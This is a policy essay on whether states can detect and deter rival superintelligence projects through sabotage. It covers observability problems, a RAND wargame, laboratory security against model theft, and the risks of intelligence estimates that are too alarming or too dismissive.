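The claim that rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time is probably the weakest part of the argument. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt it. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. A breakthrough could come too quickly for analysts to report it in time. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. The spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can check a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too.

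Arnold describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that the first superintelligence probably won't produce a signal like the radioactive debris that revealed the first Soviet bomb test. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials doubted that the Soviets had tested a bomb. People might recognise superintelligence only gradually, especially if it didn't resemble human intelligence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is a clear red line.

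Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of fully automated AI research is a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "severe", and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid.

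The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research is hard to see from outside. Even if the process took six months, a rival might spend most of that time trying to find out whether it had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. This is true, but a policy of sabotage encourages officials to act on weak evidence. Suppose leaders believe that missing a real bid for dominance would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project. To minimise expected harm, they should attack whenever the probability of a real bid is above about 9 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects. If they think missing a real bid would be 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

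Starting with minor sabotage makes these mistakes less dangerous, since corrupting a training run is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line. But engineers may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault, and even if they recognise it, they may not know who did it or why.

### Would threats of sabotage work?

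Gladstone's report claims that one kind of attack, costing as little as $20,000, could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Outsiders can't check this because the public version omits the details. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Both claims could be true, because a cheap attack might disable one building without stopping a company that has twenty.

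The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A government that gives in loses its AI programme, roughly what it would lose if it kept going and the rival attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined government, because protecting the project would use up money that could have paid for research, and refusing to negotiate would reveal the government's intentions. Threats could plausibly slow a project, but a government that spends more on protection and refuses to talk may simply be afraid of attack.

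### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how American officials might respond to alarming intelligence. RAND ran the scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Participants acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with someone playing the National Security Advisor.

They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In the second part, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support.

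Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were believable. They discussed what was holding American companies back and often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

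The intelligence in the scenario also left open the most important question, whether China's engineers could build AGI in 12 months. Evidence that China's leaders had chosen that deadline would show only what they wanted. A real intelligence estimate could express high confidence that the leaders had chosen the deadline and low confidence that the engineers would meet it. Officials who heard only "AGI in 12 months" might treat both judgments as equally certain.

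Six runs are too few to predict what real officials would do, and players don't have to live with the consequences. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that repeating a game averages out some of the players' quirks but never all of them. Girven, also of RAND, says the aim of its two-hour exercises is preparedness, not prediction. To measure the effect of the intelligence, researchers would have to vary it between runs, for example by expressing confidence in one version and stressing doubt in another. Still, the exercise gives good reason to expect that officials with the same evidence will disagree and will need technical experts who can check a claim quickly.

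### Protecting laboratories from theft

Better security makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model, but also to confirm that the laboratory isn't doing something dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the highest of RAND's five levels of laboratory security as protection against spy organisations with more than 1,000 staff. This level could require computers with no outside connection, strict checks on hardware and constant monitoring of employees. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report that proposed the levels, says the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the best models.

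Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

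Mazarr instead recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities so that no one could gain by attacking them. He also wants it to promise not to attack China's AI projects and to be more open about its policy. The promise might reassure China, but concealing the facilities would make it harder for China to check what they were doing.

Deliberately leaving laboratories open to spies would be a poor way to reassure a rival. The same weaknesses would let in criminals and other governments, and a spy who can read a model's test results may also be able to copy its weights. A government could protect the weights while letting outsiders check some facts, such as how many chips a project uses or how its model performs on agreed tests, but a rival would wonder whether the project had a better model it hadn't shown. Until verification technology improves, better security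 will probably mean less reassurance. Better security still seems worthwhile, because a thief can use a stolen model immediately and nobody can take it back.

### Estimates that are too alarming or too dismissive

An alarming estimate can help bring about what it describes. Suppose American agencies report that China has begun an all-out effort to build superintelligence, when it has only increased its spending. The United States responds with larger budgets, more secrecy and tighter export controls. Chinese analysts conclude that the United States has begun an all-out effort and advise their leaders to do the same. If they do, the original estimate will appear to have been right.

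Mazarr writes that neither government seems to think it is in such a sprint yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A mistaken estimate that a final race had begun could therefore do a lot of damage.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous a faster race would be. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on the race staying open, but leading American companies now publish less about their methods than they used to, so Brundage's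 concern seems better founded.

Underestimating a rival's AI leaves a country unprepared. If officials believe that Chinese models are years behind, as many did before DeepSeek released R1, they have little reason to press banks and hospitals to fix their software. Arnold notes that under MAIM a rival would have a motive to encourage this mistake by spreading false information that made its AI look weaker, because others would be more likely to sabotage projects that seemed strong. The threat of sabotage could therefore make the intelligence it depends on less reliable.

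### People and companies under suspicion

Intelligence about foreign AI also affects people who have done nothing wrong. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. Full government background checks on these researchers could take months or years, and investigators might be unable to complete many of the checks. If spies are rare, most people who come under suspicion will be innocent.

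Treating these researchers as suspects could also help the country the government fears. In 1950, American authorities withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California, because they suspected he was a Communist. They restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile development.

Security rules that apply to every employee are fairer than rules based on nationality, and they probably catch more kinds of spy. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA secrets in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. A laboratory could do the same for access to model weights.

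Mistaken suspicion can also harm companies. A cloud provider that an agency wrongly links to smuggling could lose its supply of chips, and it would struggle to defend itself if the evidence were secret. It could apply for a licence again once the government corrected the mistake. But if a rival state mistakenly sabotaged a data centre that was only running a shopping assistant, customers would lose their service before anyone could correct the mistake.
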